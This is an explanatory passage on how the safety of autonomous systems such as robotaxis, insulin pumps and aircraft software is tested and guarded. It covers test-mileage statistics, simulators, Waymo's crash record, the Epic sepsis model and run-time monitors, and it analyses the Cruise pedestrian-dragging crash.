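*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a car would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

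That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. To measure a death rate to within 20 per cent, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, since the relative uncertainty of a count *x* is roughly 1.96 ÷ √*x*. The table gives the miles needed to do this, and the miles needed for an 80 per cent chance of showing that autonomous cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, if they are.

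| What the cars must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 per cent below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements in safety are harder to detect. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 215 billion miles of driving to detect the improvement if cars were only 5 per cent safer than people. They concluded that developers could not prove a car's safety through test driving before releasing it, at least as far as deaths and injuries were concerned.

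When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had covered about 1.3 million miles in six years. Its successor, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is almost exactly the smallest mileage in their column for deaths. But that mileage assumes no deaths, and some crashes involving Waymo's cars have been fatal. In January 2025, for instance, a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into several stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo car, and killed someone in another. Counting even one death, whoever caused it, puts the upper limit on the death rate at 4.7 ÷ 271.3 million, or about 1.7 deaths per 100 million miles. That is above the human average Kalra and Paddock used, so Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show that its rate is lower. Waymo says it has too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths.

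*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, fairly objects that this way of counting leaves out what developers know about a car besides its mileage. They have already taken many precautions before the car goes on the road, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to their earlier confidence.

As an invented example, suppose a new car is either good, with 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or bad, with 3. After 100 million miles without a death, engineers who began 50 per cent sure that the car was good should be about 92 per cent sure, while those who began 90 per cent sure should be about 99 per cent sure. The remaining doubt is about eight times as large in the first case, so the starting figure needs support from other evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this better reasoning.

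### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation sets a much harder target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why this is reasonable. Over 30 years, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met the target for one critical system would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

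By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, showing in advance that a system fails no more than once per billion hours on average would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that the first failure would be expected only after more than a million years of testing one unit, or 114 years of testing 10,000 units at once.

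Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If all people know about a program is that it has run for some period without failing, they should give it only even odds of doing so again. A thousand hours without failure therefore support a guess of about another thousand, far short of a billion.

Testers also fix the faults they find, but reliability may not rise quickly enough to close the gap. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 units after the 40th failure to 1,054 after the 130th. Reliability had risen less than fourfold, while total testing time had grown almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, and each later one takes longer to find and makes less difference when removed. A repair can also introduce a new fault, in which case the hours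 without failure before the repair are poor evidence about the repaired program.

Developers of aircraft software cannot demonstrate the required figure by testing before the aircraft enters service, so regulators have to rely on how the developers designed and checked the software. This does not mean that the software is dangerous. Littlewood and Strigini revisited their argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and stood by it. They complained that the industry still had little hard evidence of how well the recommended design and checking practices work.

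### Testing every combination

Instead of waiting for failures to turn up by chance, engineers can try to test everything a machine might encounter. Suppose its behaviour depends on only 30 conditions, each of which is either present or absent. The number of combinations is

*2³⁰ = 1,073,741,824*

At one test a second, the work would take 34 years. One more condition would double it.

Engineers can run far fewer tests if most failures depend on only a few conditions at a time. For example, three settings of an insulin system, each with two possible values, have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of values for any two settings.

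| Test | Exercise setting | Radio link | Insulin left in pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Working | Plenty |
| 2 | Off | Lost | Little |
| 3 | On | Working | Little |
| 4 | On | Lost | Plenty |

If the pump fails whenever the exercise setting is on and the radio link is lost, test 4 will trigger the failure, whatever the third setting is. The number of tests avoided grows rapidly with the number of conditions. For 30 conditions, eight well-chosen tests are enough to include every pair.

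Dolores Wallace and Richard Kuhn found some encouraging evidence for this method in *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* (2001). They studied medical devices recalled in the United States between 1983 and 1997 because of faulty software. In 109 cases the records were detailed enough to show what had triggered the failure. About two thirds of these failures needed only one condition, such as a particular input value, about 97 per cent needed no more than two, and none needed more than four. Later studies of other software, including a web browser, found more failures that needed three or more conditions, but none that needed more than six.

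The Therac-25 overdoses in Tyler also needed roughly two conditions, a change from X-rays to electrons and an operator who made it within about eight seconds. Testing every pair of conditions would have exposed the fault only if someone had included typing speed among them. The method shortens testing once engineers have listed the conditions, but deciding what belongs on the list is still the hardest part of their work. Wallace and Kuhn's records also include only failures that people noticed and reported in enough detail, which may favour simple ones.

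The finding probably does not carry over to learned components. In ordinary software, a condition usually sends the program down a particular branch, and every input that meets the condition is handled the same way, so one test can stand for many cases. A neural network that detects cyclists has no such branches for "rain" or "night". It may recognise one cyclist on a rainy night and miss the next because of a reflection or the angle of a wheel.

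Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, collected examples of errors by vision programs from research of the time. Four black and white stickers on a stop sign led one program to read it as a 45 mile-per-hour speed limit. Vision programs also had trouble with a motorcycle lying on its side and a sign partly hidden by a branch. Few engineers would have included four small stickers in a list of conditions to test. Cummings concluded more broadly that such software lacked a kind of reasoning that driving requires. Waymo's later record makes that conclusion look too pessimistic for ordinary city traffic, but testers still face the difficulty of anticipating such conditions.

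Engineers can still use combination testing to choose the situations in which they test a learned component. Listing weather, lighting, road layouts and types of road user helps them notice, for example, that they have never tested it with a cyclist at a roundabout in fog. They then need to test many different scenes for each combination, because passing in one scene is weak evidence that the component will pass in the others.

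### Simulated patients and simulated streets

Computers can run tests much faster than real time, especially for machines that make decisions infrequently. A flight controller may make ten or more decisions a second, but an insulin program makes one about every five minutes. If a computer can simulate each insulin decision in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives about 380 years of computing to reach one expected failure at their one-in-a-billion rate. A thousand computers could do it in under five months. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They warned that the main doubt would then be about the test itself, including whether engineers can trust the program that checks each answer.

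An insulin program cannot be tested this way without a simulated body. The best-known one comes from the universities of Virginia and Padova, and in 2008 the FDA accepted it in place of animal trials for testing closed-loop insulin programs. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues described it in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). It contains 300 virtual patients, of whom 100 are adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. At each step, the simulator computes roughly

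*change in blood glucose = glucose from food + glucose from the liver − glucose the body uses or excretes*

Other equations describe how food leaves the stomach, how insulin travels from under the skin into the blood, and how the sensor's reading differs from the real glucose level. The virtual patients all share these equations but have different numbers in them, so one unit of insulin lowers glucose much more in some than in others. The control program receives the simulated readings and orders doses as it would from a real pump.

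The case for replacing animals was strong. A laboratory can test a program on only a few dogs, and their bodies handle glucose differently from a person's. With the simulator, researchers can test the program on a hundred virtual children in an afternoon. They can also simulate meals that the children forget to report, which nobody would try with a real child without good reason to think it safe. Developers should reject or repair a program that makes many virtual patients' blood glucose dangerously low. If all the virtual patients stay safe, a cautious trial in people is justified, and the FDA still requires one.

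To judge whether the virtual patients are realistic, researchers compare them with people whose measurements they did not use to build the model. They check whether real patients fall within the range of the simulated ones, and whether the simulator can reproduce an individual's glucose over several hours. In *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces of a Clinical Trial* (2014), Roberto Visentin and colleagues compared the simulator with after-meal data from 24 people with type 1 diabetes. The match was good, but the group was small and the meals were supervised.

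The simulator's history shows that such a match has limits. Its developers later improved how it represents very low glucose, the state that matters most for safety. They had built earlier versions around single meals, and in 2018 they added changes in a patient's response to insulin over the day. The simulator includes events such as flu or a patient lying on the sensor only if somebody has programmed them in. Tests of a control program can therefore miss the same hazards that its designers missed, especially if the same people work on the program and the tests.

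Simulating a street is harder because other people react. The simplest method is to replay a recorded drive with new software in control of the car. But if the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded driver behind does not react and may hit the car. Engineers can replace the recording with simulated drivers who respond, but then the result depends on how well those drivers imitate real ones. Engineers can check this by comparing simulated drives with real ones at the same junction, and by testing whether the simulator predicts how many near misses the fleet later has.

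Simulation lets engineers study fatal crashes without waiting for new ones. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the kinds of crashes that human drivers have, but it cannot reveal crashes that only a robotaxi would have, because the police files contained none of those.

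### Waymo's crash record

The strongest evidence about robotaxis now comes from their driving on public roads. Waymo publishes data on its crashes in five urban areas up to June 2026, and compares the number of crashes with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. It reports the first three comparisons below as differences, and the approximate counts are calculated from those.

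| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The figures include crashes that another driver caused. Waymo's advantage is greatest at junctions, with 15 injury crashes between vehicles against an expected 404. It is much smaller in rear-end crashes, with 88 against an expected 169, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit by an inattentive driver behind it.

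The count of three serious crashes is small and could easily have been one or six by chance. The usual 95 per cent interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8. If the figure of 58 for human drivers is right, the real reduction lies between about 85 and 99 per cent. The same calculation for crashes with any injury gives a narrower range, roughly 79 to 85 per cent.

Some of the results for single cities are weaker than they look. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no better than human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having none. In Los Angeles the human rate implies ten, so a record of none is much more convincing. The 3 ÷ *n* rule likewise implies that a clean record is strong evidence only when at least three failures would otherwise have been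 expected.

The comparison depends on whether the expected figures are fair. Waymo's researchers take them from police records for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leave out freeways, and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They raise the figure for human drivers for all injuries because drivers fail to report about a third of injury crashes. They make no such correction for serious injuries, which if anything understates Waymo's advantage. They could not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

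The group of human drivers also includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars, and ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* suggests that new cars with modern safety features would be a better comparison. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, made that comparison over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars led to 90 per cent fewer injury claims than recent models with human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer than human-driven cars in general, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Nobody has good figures for the miles that sober, attentive people drive. Even if such drivers had only half as many serious crashes as the average, they would be expected to have 29, almost ten times Waymo's three.

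Robotaxis travel between customers with nobody inside to injure, which probably lowers Waymo's injury figures a little. This cannot explain why airbag crashes fell by the same 82 per cent, since airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car.

Waymo's own staff did most of this work, but others have been able to check it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025 and gives the method and the results for the first 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, it reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer with injured pedestrians, close to the later figures. Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, an outside expert whom ArenaEV quotes, thinks the distance is long enough for a direct comparison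 and finds the agreement between cities reassuring.

In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial scrapes that a human driver would never mention, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers had, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

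The institute's results varied more from city to city. Waymo had 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 per cent more in Austin, where it had driven little. These percentages include crashes that only damaged vehicles, so they do not contradict Waymo's larger reductions in injuries. They also depend on the researchers' judgement of what people would report. The institute pointed out that other robotaxi companies do not publish their driverless miles, so nobody can calculate their crash rates.

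Together, these studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than average human drivers would have on the same city streets. The evidence is weaker for any particular version of the software, because Waymo combines the miles driven by all versions. The findings do not extend to other companies' cars.

### A good average with a repeated failure inside it

A fleet's crash rate is a sum over all the situations its cars meet:

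*crashes per mile = sum of (how often each situation occurs per mile × chance of a crash in it)*

A rare enough situation adds almost nothing to the overall injury crash rate, even if the cars handle it badly every time. Suppose a robotaxi meets a certain kind of roadworks once every 100,000 miles, makes the same mistake half the time, and injures someone in one of every hundred mistakes. This adds 0.05 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's overall rate is 0.67, with a margin of error of about 0.1, so the increase would be too small to detect. Over 271 million miles, however, the fleet would have made the mistake more than 1,300 times and injured people in about 14 crashes.

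Safety statistics can also miss mistakes that have not yet hurt anyone. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026 after cars repeatedly entered closed construction zones. Yet Waymo's crash rate per mile was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. The published comparison could not have revealed the problem because it leaves out freeways and counts injuries and airbag deployments, not wrong turns into construction zones.

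A passenger deciding whether to get in can reasonably rely on the average failure rate. A regulator also has to ask whether the failures have something in common, such as happening near roadworks, because a road worker is there every day and benefits much less when the cars drive safely elsewhere. Testers can help by reporting results separately for each situation they know to be difficult. Each group then contains fewer miles, and the 3 ÷ *n* rule has to be applied separately to each group, with *n* as the miles in that group.

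### When the system moves to a new place

Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program has no single reliability, since the same program may fail often for one user and hardly ever for another. They knew of no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. Hospitals later ran into this problem with a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

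Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, had developed the program from the records of three health organisations. It combined a patient's vital signs, test results and other data into a score, and alerted staff when the score was high. It only gave advice, so it was not autonomous. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it with little published evidence of how it performed outside Epic's own tests.

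In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction program at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often it scored a patient with sepsis higher than a patient without, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. Epic had reported 76 to 83 per cent, but the result across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan was 63 per cent. At the alert level the hospital used, the program missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about one in eight of those patients had sepsis.

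The move to a new hospital was only part of the problem. Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently, and the program used doctors' orders for antibiotics as one of its signals. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues examined this reliance on doctors' decisions, again with Michigan patients. Using scores from the whole hospital stay, the program ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 53 per cent when the researchers used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the usual test for a bloodstream infection. The program had apparently learned largely to recognise patients whom doctors already suspected of having sepsis, so its scores, though accurate over the whole stay, were not much use as a warning.

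Epic revised the program in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it, so the Michigan figures don't measure the current version's performance. A mediocre predictor can still help if staff have a good way of responding to it, as the old version did in a randomised trial at an emergency department in Cleveland. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) sent its alerts to both doctors and pharmacists, and patients with sepsis received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0.

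Training the program at each hospital should improve the fit, but it also produces a slightly different program each time, so a good result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the program will work at the next. A hospital can easily run its own test by letting the program score patients for a while without showing anyone the alerts, then comparing the scores with what happened. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, about 1,500 hospital stays would include a hundred cases, which a large hospital could collect within a month. A robotaxi company entering a new city can count minor collisions almost as quickly, but to measure the rate of deaths it would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles in that city alone.

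## Limits, monitors and human fallback during operation

Engineers who cannot predict everything a machine will do can still restrict what it can do. They can keep it out of conditions that it may handle badly, or add a simpler mechanism that overrules its dangerous commands. They can also have it stop, or call a person, when it cannot continue. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, describe a trend towards such run-time checks and away from trying to ensure correctness at the design stage. They think it unrealistic to analyse every cause of risk in advance when the surroundings are so complex. None of these measures requires anyone to understand how a neural network reaches its decisions, but each depends on other knowledge, such as which conditions the machine may handle badly or which commands are dangerous.

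### Narrowing the operating domain

A company can prevent its self-driving cars from crashing in snow by keeping them in the depot when snow is forecast. It doesn't have to find out why the software struggles in snow, or how often.

A speed limit helps in almost every situation, because the distance a car needs to brake to a stop grows with the square of its speed:

*braking distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)*

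A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 51 metres to stop from 60 miles per hour and 13 metres from 30. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the software more time to correct a mistake about what is ahead.

In medicine, the equivalent is often a restriction on who may use a device. In 2016, the FDA approved the first hybrid closed-loop insulin system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, only for people aged 14 and over. It later extended the approval to children aged seven and over. It warned against use by children under seven and by anyone who needs less than eight units of insulin a day. An error of half a unit matters little to an adult who takes 50 units a day, but it is a tenth of the daily dose for a small child who takes five.

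Regulators can also limit the number of machines in operation. In August 2023, California asked the robotaxi company Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. A smaller fleet reduces the harm that a fault shared by all the cars can do, though it does not make any one car safer.

These restrictions may exclude some of the families that would gain most from automation, such as those in which parents get up several times a night to check the glucose of a five-year-old with diabetes.

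Restrictions also work only against conditions that somebody has named and that a person or the machine can detect. Fog can form halfway through a trip, and a person with an insulin pump can catch flu. The surroundings of autonomous systems can also change abruptly, as they did during the San Francisco power cut. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), the report of a series of American workshops, warns of such changes.

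### A simple monitor over a complex controller

Inside the operating domain, engineers can let a complex, high-performance controller, such as a neural network, run the machine while a simple, safe one stands ready to replace it. The safe controller can do much less, perhaps only brake, but engineers can check it thoroughly. A run-time monitor switches control between the two. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that the inventors of this arrangement, called Simplex, wanted to try out new controllers on dangerous equipment.

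The monitor has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, but no controller can save it. The monitor must therefore keep the car in states from which the safe controller can still stop it. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *b* the deceleration that the brakes can reliably produce, the distance left over after full braking is

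*h = d − v² ÷ 2b*

The car can still stop in time as long as *h* is not negative. Because it keeps moving while the monitor checks and the brakes respond, the monitor needs a margin, ε, and the switching condition is

*hand control to the safe controller when h ≤ ε*

A car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every tenth of a second and the brakes take another three tenths to respond, the car may travel 8 metres before it starts to slow. The monitor should therefore intervene when a wall is 33 metres away, or slightly sooner if the car might be speeding up. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set such a margin using the time between checks and the fastest rate at which the machine's state can change.

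The condition does not refer to the complex controller, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, the proof of safety gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat it after every software change. This greatly helps a company that retrains its neural networks every few weeks. The monitor can also leave the complex controller in charge and change only its dangerous commands, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls shielding.

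The US Air Force has such a monitor on its F-16 fighters, with a human pilot instead of a complex controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. As his instructor shouted over the radio for the third time, telling him to recover, the system rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

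Flight and braking follow well-known equations, but many machines and their surroundings do not. Nesti and colleagues put monitors over neural networks on a balancing pendulum and a small wheeled rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate the states from which the safe controller would recover. The rover's surroundings were too varied for that, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles. The monitors handled the networks' errors in both cases, but when engineers choose a limit by judgement, they have no proof that the machine can always recover.

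### Dose caps, suspension and manual mode

An insulin system has to intervene even earlier than a car, because its equivalent of braking is weak. The pump can stop, but it cannot take back insulin that is already under the skin. A monitor therefore needs to check each dose before the pump delivers it. A simple version allows at most

*extra dose = (glucose − lowest safe glucose − margin) ÷ correction factor − insulin still active*

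For example, a wearer might have a glucose level of 11 mmol/L and 2 units of insulin still active, with each unit lowering glucose by 2 mmol/L. If the lowest safe level is 4 mmol/L and the margin is 1 mmol/L, the cap is (11 − 4 − 1) ÷ 2 − 2 = 1 unit. If an error in the control program produces an order for 5 units, the pump delivers 1. The formula leaves out food and exercise, and commercial systems use more elaborate limits.

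The next safeguard is automatic suspension of the insulin pump. Richard Bergenstal and colleagues tested it in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia* (2013), with 247 people who had type 1 diabetes and were prone to low glucose at night. Half had a pump that stopped insulin for up to two hours when the sensor's glucose reading fell to a set limit. Over three months, they had about 32 per cent fewer night-time lows than people with the same kind of sensor and pump but no suspension, and their long-term glucose control was no worse.

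The 670G added a return to manual mode. If its control program had delivered insulin at the maximum permitted rate for four hours, or at the minimum for two and a half, the pump switched to a fixed, cautious background rate for up to 90 minutes. Delivery at either limit for that long probably meant that something was wrong with the sensor, the tube or the program's estimate of the wearer's needs. If the wearer had not dealt with the problem by the end of the 90 minutes, the pump went back to the schedule that the wearer and doctor had programmed. This is close to Simplex, with the fixed rate as the safe controller. The monitor could trigger the switch without identifying the fault.

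### How monitors fail

A monitor can be free of errors and still allow harm if it relies on the same bad sensor reading as the program it checks. Suppose the wearer's sensor shows 11 mmol/L when the real level is 8. The cap still permits 1 unit, which brings the active insulin to 3 units, and glucose falls toward 8 − (3 × 2) = 2 mmol/L, a medical emergency.

A cap that ignores the sensor avoids this problem. If the pump can never deliver more than 1 unit above the background rate in four hours, the program's mistakes can lower this wearer's glucose by at most about 2 mmol/L in that time. But a wearer whose glucose really is 14 needs 4 units to reach 6, and the same cap would make that take most of the day. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend monitors to reduce how much people must trust learned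 components, but they advise engineers never to assume that two mechanisms fail independently. In a car with two cameras and two copies of the same network, both copies may miss the same cyclist. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues for backups that use different methods or kinds of sensor.

The monitor's assumptions can also be wrong. The car in the braking example needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road, but on ice its brakes might produce only 2 metres per second squared, and it would need 100 metres. A monitor that waits until 33 metres will act far too late, even though its proof is correct. Hobbs and colleagues state that such guarantees become invalid when the real machine differs significantly from the model. Engineers can assume the worst road surface, but then the car will brake for things it could easily have avoided.

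Unnecessary interventions are a safety problem because they lead people to switch the monitor off. The F-16 system's developers required it first to do no harm, second not to interfere, and third to prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. The developers therefore set the timing using tests in which pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The system was to intervene less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

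The 670G did less well on this point. Rayhan Lal and colleagues (2019) studied its first year in ordinary use and found that about a third of users had stopped using its automatic mode by the end, most often because of trouble with the sensor. Each required blood test or return to manual mode may have been justified, but together they led people back to a treatment with fewer safeguards. Later systems interrupt their users less.

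*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) finds the same trade-off in calculating the states from which the safe controller can recover. If engineers can prove recovery for only a few of these states, the monitor has to take over early and often. A better calculation gives the complex controller more freedom while keeping the proof, but it may need more computing power than a small device has.

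A monitor also adds interactions to the system. Nesti and colleagues warn that a machine can become unstable if control passes back and forth between two controllers. A car might brake, come back inside its limits, accelerate and brake again. Engineers can prevent this by keeping the safe controller in charge until the machine is well clear of danger. Monitors on separate parts can also conflict, a problem Uber's engineers faced with the two braking systems in their Tempe test car. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that giving each component its own monitor does not protect the whole system, because the components affect one another.

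### When stopping is not safe

After a monitor intervenes, the machine must reach a safe state. For a robotaxi, this is usually a stop, which the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the official definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the remaining risk is not minimal.

Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, had a graded set of fallbacks for its cars. A car finished its shift if a fault was harmless, pulled over if the fault was more serious, and stopped quickly in its lane if it lost its main driving software entirely. After a collision, the software chose between an emergency stop and pulling over based on its estimate of the collision's severity.

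On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. At Cruise's request, the engineering firm Exponent reconstructed what followed, and Cruise (2024) published the review with many passages blacked out.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | What happened |
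|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of the point of impact |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | It hits her at 18.6 miles per hour, and a front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already pulling over |
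| 5.8 | Unequal wheel speeds trigger another stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) |

The car pulled over because its software had misclassified the collision. Just before the impact, the lidar sensors detected only the woman's raised leg. The software calculated that she was beside the car and recorded a side impact, which called for a milder response than a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but its map had the edge of that lane in the wrong place, so the software searched for a better place to stop. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

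Exponent and Koopman differ more over the first impact. Exponent thought that the car might not have been able to avoid it, and that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. Koopman stresses Exponent's own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that moment, so the car would have had to react with no delay, which is a lot to expect. His criticism of the car's earlier behavior is stronger. The car had tracked her as she stood stranded in the next lane with the Nissan approaching, and it kept accelerating. Its planning software never accounted for a possible collision between her and the Nissan.

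The pull-over manoeuvre had a sensible purpose, since a car stopped in traffic is a hazard. Cruise had also faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets, and Koopman suspects that this influenced the design. He recommends that a car wait for remote staff after a collision, and that it not move until it has located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath it. This seems right on a city street, where blocking traffic for a few minutes does little harm by comparison. But on a motorway at night, a stationary car might cause a worse crash than the first.

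The check that ended the dragging was much simpler than the one that had started it. The cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The car stopped because a comparison of wheel speeds showed that one wheel was turning out of step with the others. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet. The wheel-speed check had not been designed to detect a trapped person, but it was independent of the software's mistaken interpretation of the scene.

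An insulin system can safely suspend delivery only for a limited time. The pump holds only fast-acting insulin, so if it stops, the wearer has no long-acting reserve, and within hours the body can begin to produce dangerous acids. Systems therefore resume delivery after a while or fall back on the programmed rate.

### Handing control to a person

Designers often make a person the last safeguard. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this safeguard is weaker than it seems. Designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they cannot automate. The operator must also watch for failures, although research on attention had shown that even motivated people cannot keep a close watch for more than about half an hour when little happens. The operator's manual skills fade from lack of use, and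 when the operator has to take over, the situation is likely to be unusually difficult. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

Researchers have since measured how quickly drivers take over, mostly in simulators. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average response time of about 2.7 seconds, but individual times vary widely. In an experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), drivers who faced no emergency took between about 2 and 26 seconds. When Christian Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, those with less time decided faster but generally responded worse.

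Seven seconds is a long way on a fast road. A car at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres per second, so it covers

*29 × 7 ≈ 200 metres*

before the seven seconds are over. The slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment would have covered about 750 metres. Even then a driver may only have taken hold of the wheel. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, which is more than a kilometre at that speed. A car that may need help within seconds therefore has to deal with the danger itself, and can ask a person only about what to do afterwards.

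### Remote staff and supervising clinicians

Robotaxi companies have largely accepted this limit. Waymo's remote agents only advise the car. At 25 miles per hour a car travels 56 metres in five seconds, so an agent who takes that long to reply cannot help in an emergency, such as a child running into the road. The arrangement makes sense when a car is waiting at a blocked street and needs someone to interpret the scene.

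Human fallback also depends on how often the cars ask for help. If each request takes an agent half a minute, about 70 agents can handle about 8,400 requests an hour from 3,000 cars, or fewer than three per car. That may be enough on an ordinary day, but not when many cars ask at once, as in the San Francisco power cut. Companies can hire more agents, but most of them would be waiting for a rare event, a job that Bainbridge thought people did badly.

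The Cruise crash also shows that a person can act as a fallback only if the system detects that it needs one. Remote staff connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but the software had already acted. *Assured Autonomy* warns that coordination between a machine and its operator can also introduce new failures.

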